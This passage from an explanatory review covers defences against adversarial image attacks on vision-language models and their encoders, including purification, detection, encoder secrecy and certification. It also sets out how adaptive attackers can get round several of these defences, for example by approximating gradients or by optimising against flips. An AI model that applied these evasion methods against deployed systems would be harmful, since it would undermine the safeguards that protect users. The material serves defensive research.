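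About half of this recovery came from voting. Without it, 22% of the pictures matched their original label with a single VAE version, compared with 25% with JPEG and 32% with a random shift and rotation. All three methods reduced the attacker's success to zero. Akbarian and colleagues didn't test the two simpler methods with voting, which might have made them work as well as the VAE.

Purification reportedly adds less than 2% to the running time, or 0.3 seconds to an 18-second process. But this figure seems to leave out the time needed to run the encoder and downstream model on all ten versions of the image. Voting is also harder to apply to a chatbot, since ten descriptions of an image will rarely be identical.

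Akbarian and colleagues ran an adaptive test, in which the attacker optimised through the VAE. No attack succeeded within 3,000 steps, and most reached a similarity to the target of less than 0.19. This is better evidence than a test in which the attacker doesn't know about the defence, but it doesn't show that no effective perturbation exists. Akbarian and colleagues attribute the failures partly to the VAE disrupting the gradient. JPEG compression also does this, but Zhang, Jha and colleagues got around it by using an approximation. An attacker could try to get around the VAE by averaging the gradient over many of its random outputs. Akbarian and colleagues also mention MagNet, an earlier defence based on autoencoders that was vulnerable to adaptive attacks.

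Malik, Naseer and Khan found that applying strong random transformations to the image raised an ordinary VLM's performance under attack from near zero to about the level of their robust models, with little loss on clean images. Their attacker had all the model's weights but didn't know about the transformations. The adaptive JPEG result suggests that the defence would be much weaker against an attacker who did.

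### Detecting altered images

A system can also look for signs of an attack and refuse to answer. Ordinary photographs keep similar embeddings when someone blurs, flips or compresses them, while many adversarial images do not. Zhang, Jha and colleagues compared ImageBind's embedding of each image with its embeddings of six slightly changed copies. The average similarity was 0.88 for clean images and 0.37 for adversarial ones, a large enough gap for a detector to use.

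The images they had optimised to survive JPEG, though not to evade the detector, averaged 0.78. They conclude that the adaptive attack defeats this defence, but some of their results are more encouraging. On AudioCLIP, flipping the image gave an average similarity of 0.97 for clean images and 0.71 for adaptive ones, with little variation within either group. A detector based on flips could probably have caught most of the adaptive images, at least until an attacker included flips in the optimisation.

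False alarms are the main drawback of detectors, because almost all the images a service receives are harmless. If one image in 10,000 is adversarial, and a detector catches 95% of those but wrongly flags 1% of ordinary images, only about one flagged image in a hundred is adversarial.

### Secret, fine-tuned and multiple encoders

Keeping the encoder secret helps only if its weights are also private. An attacker can often identify an unnamed public encoder with a short series of queries. A private encoder forces the attacker to use surrogates, which makes small perturbations much less effective. Secrecy doesn't stop an attacker who can make larger changes, however. M-Attack-V2 seldom worked on GPT-6 Astra at 4/255, but it worked on more than half of the images at 16/255. Secrecy also weakens oversight, because outside researchers can't test the encoder directly.

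Fine-tuning a public encoder gives it private weights more cheaply, but the protection depends on what the fine-tuning changes. The finished AudioCLIP resisted images that fooled a partly trained version, whereas a short fine-tuning run on the ant and bee classifier barely reduced the attack's success. Fine-tuning can protect an encoder without greatly changing how it treats clean images. FARE keeps their embeddings close to CLIP's, yet blocks nearly all the damage from adversarial images made on CLIP. A developer who ran similar training privately would deny attackers the exact weights, though public robust encoders might still be good surrogates for the private one.

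If a model uses several encoders, an attacker has to mislead more than one at a time, which isn't necessarily difficult when the encoders are public. The images that Zhang, Jha and colleagues optimised against a Vision Transformer and a ResNet together also fooled models related to each. A second encoder would add more protection if it were private or robust. The downstream model would also have to detect when the encoders disagree, since a model that relies mainly on one gains little from the other.

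### What certification can guarantee

Adversarial training relies on PGD to find the worst perturbation, and PGD can miss it, as the attack on FARE apparently did. Certified robustness replaces the search with a proof. For an encoder, the proof would show that

if max |xᵢ − x′ᵢ| ≤ r, then ‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ γ

for every pair of images x and x′. No attacker could then move an embedding by more than γ with a perturbation of at most r, whatever method they used.

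Zhang, Jha and colleagues give several reasons why this may not be enough. Existing certificates are for classifiers and prove that the label stays the same. An encoder serves many downstream models, some of which may need to distinguish embeddings less than γ apart. One way round this is to certify the encoder and a particular downstream model together, by calculating the range of values each layer could produce for any permitted input. The certificate would then cover only that task.

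Choosing r is also difficult. Zhang, Jha and colleagues show a change of more than 0.3, on a scale from 0 to 1, that leaves an image looking much the same, and a change of less than 0.3 that makes it show something different. For example, a photograph of a dog still shows a dog after the whole image is brightened by 0.35, but much smaller changes can turn a grey number on a slightly lighter background into another number. If r is below 0.3, the certificate misses some harmless-looking alterations. If it is above 0.3, the encoder has to give similar embeddings to images with different meanings, which makes it less useful.

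This argument rules out a certificate that covers every image a person would consider unchanged, but a certificate for small perturbations could still be useful. A budget of 8/255 is about 0.03 on the same scale, a tenth of the size in their example, and a certificate at that level with a small enough γ would stop many of the attacks described here. Zhang, Jha and colleagues knew of no multi-modal encoder with such a certificate.
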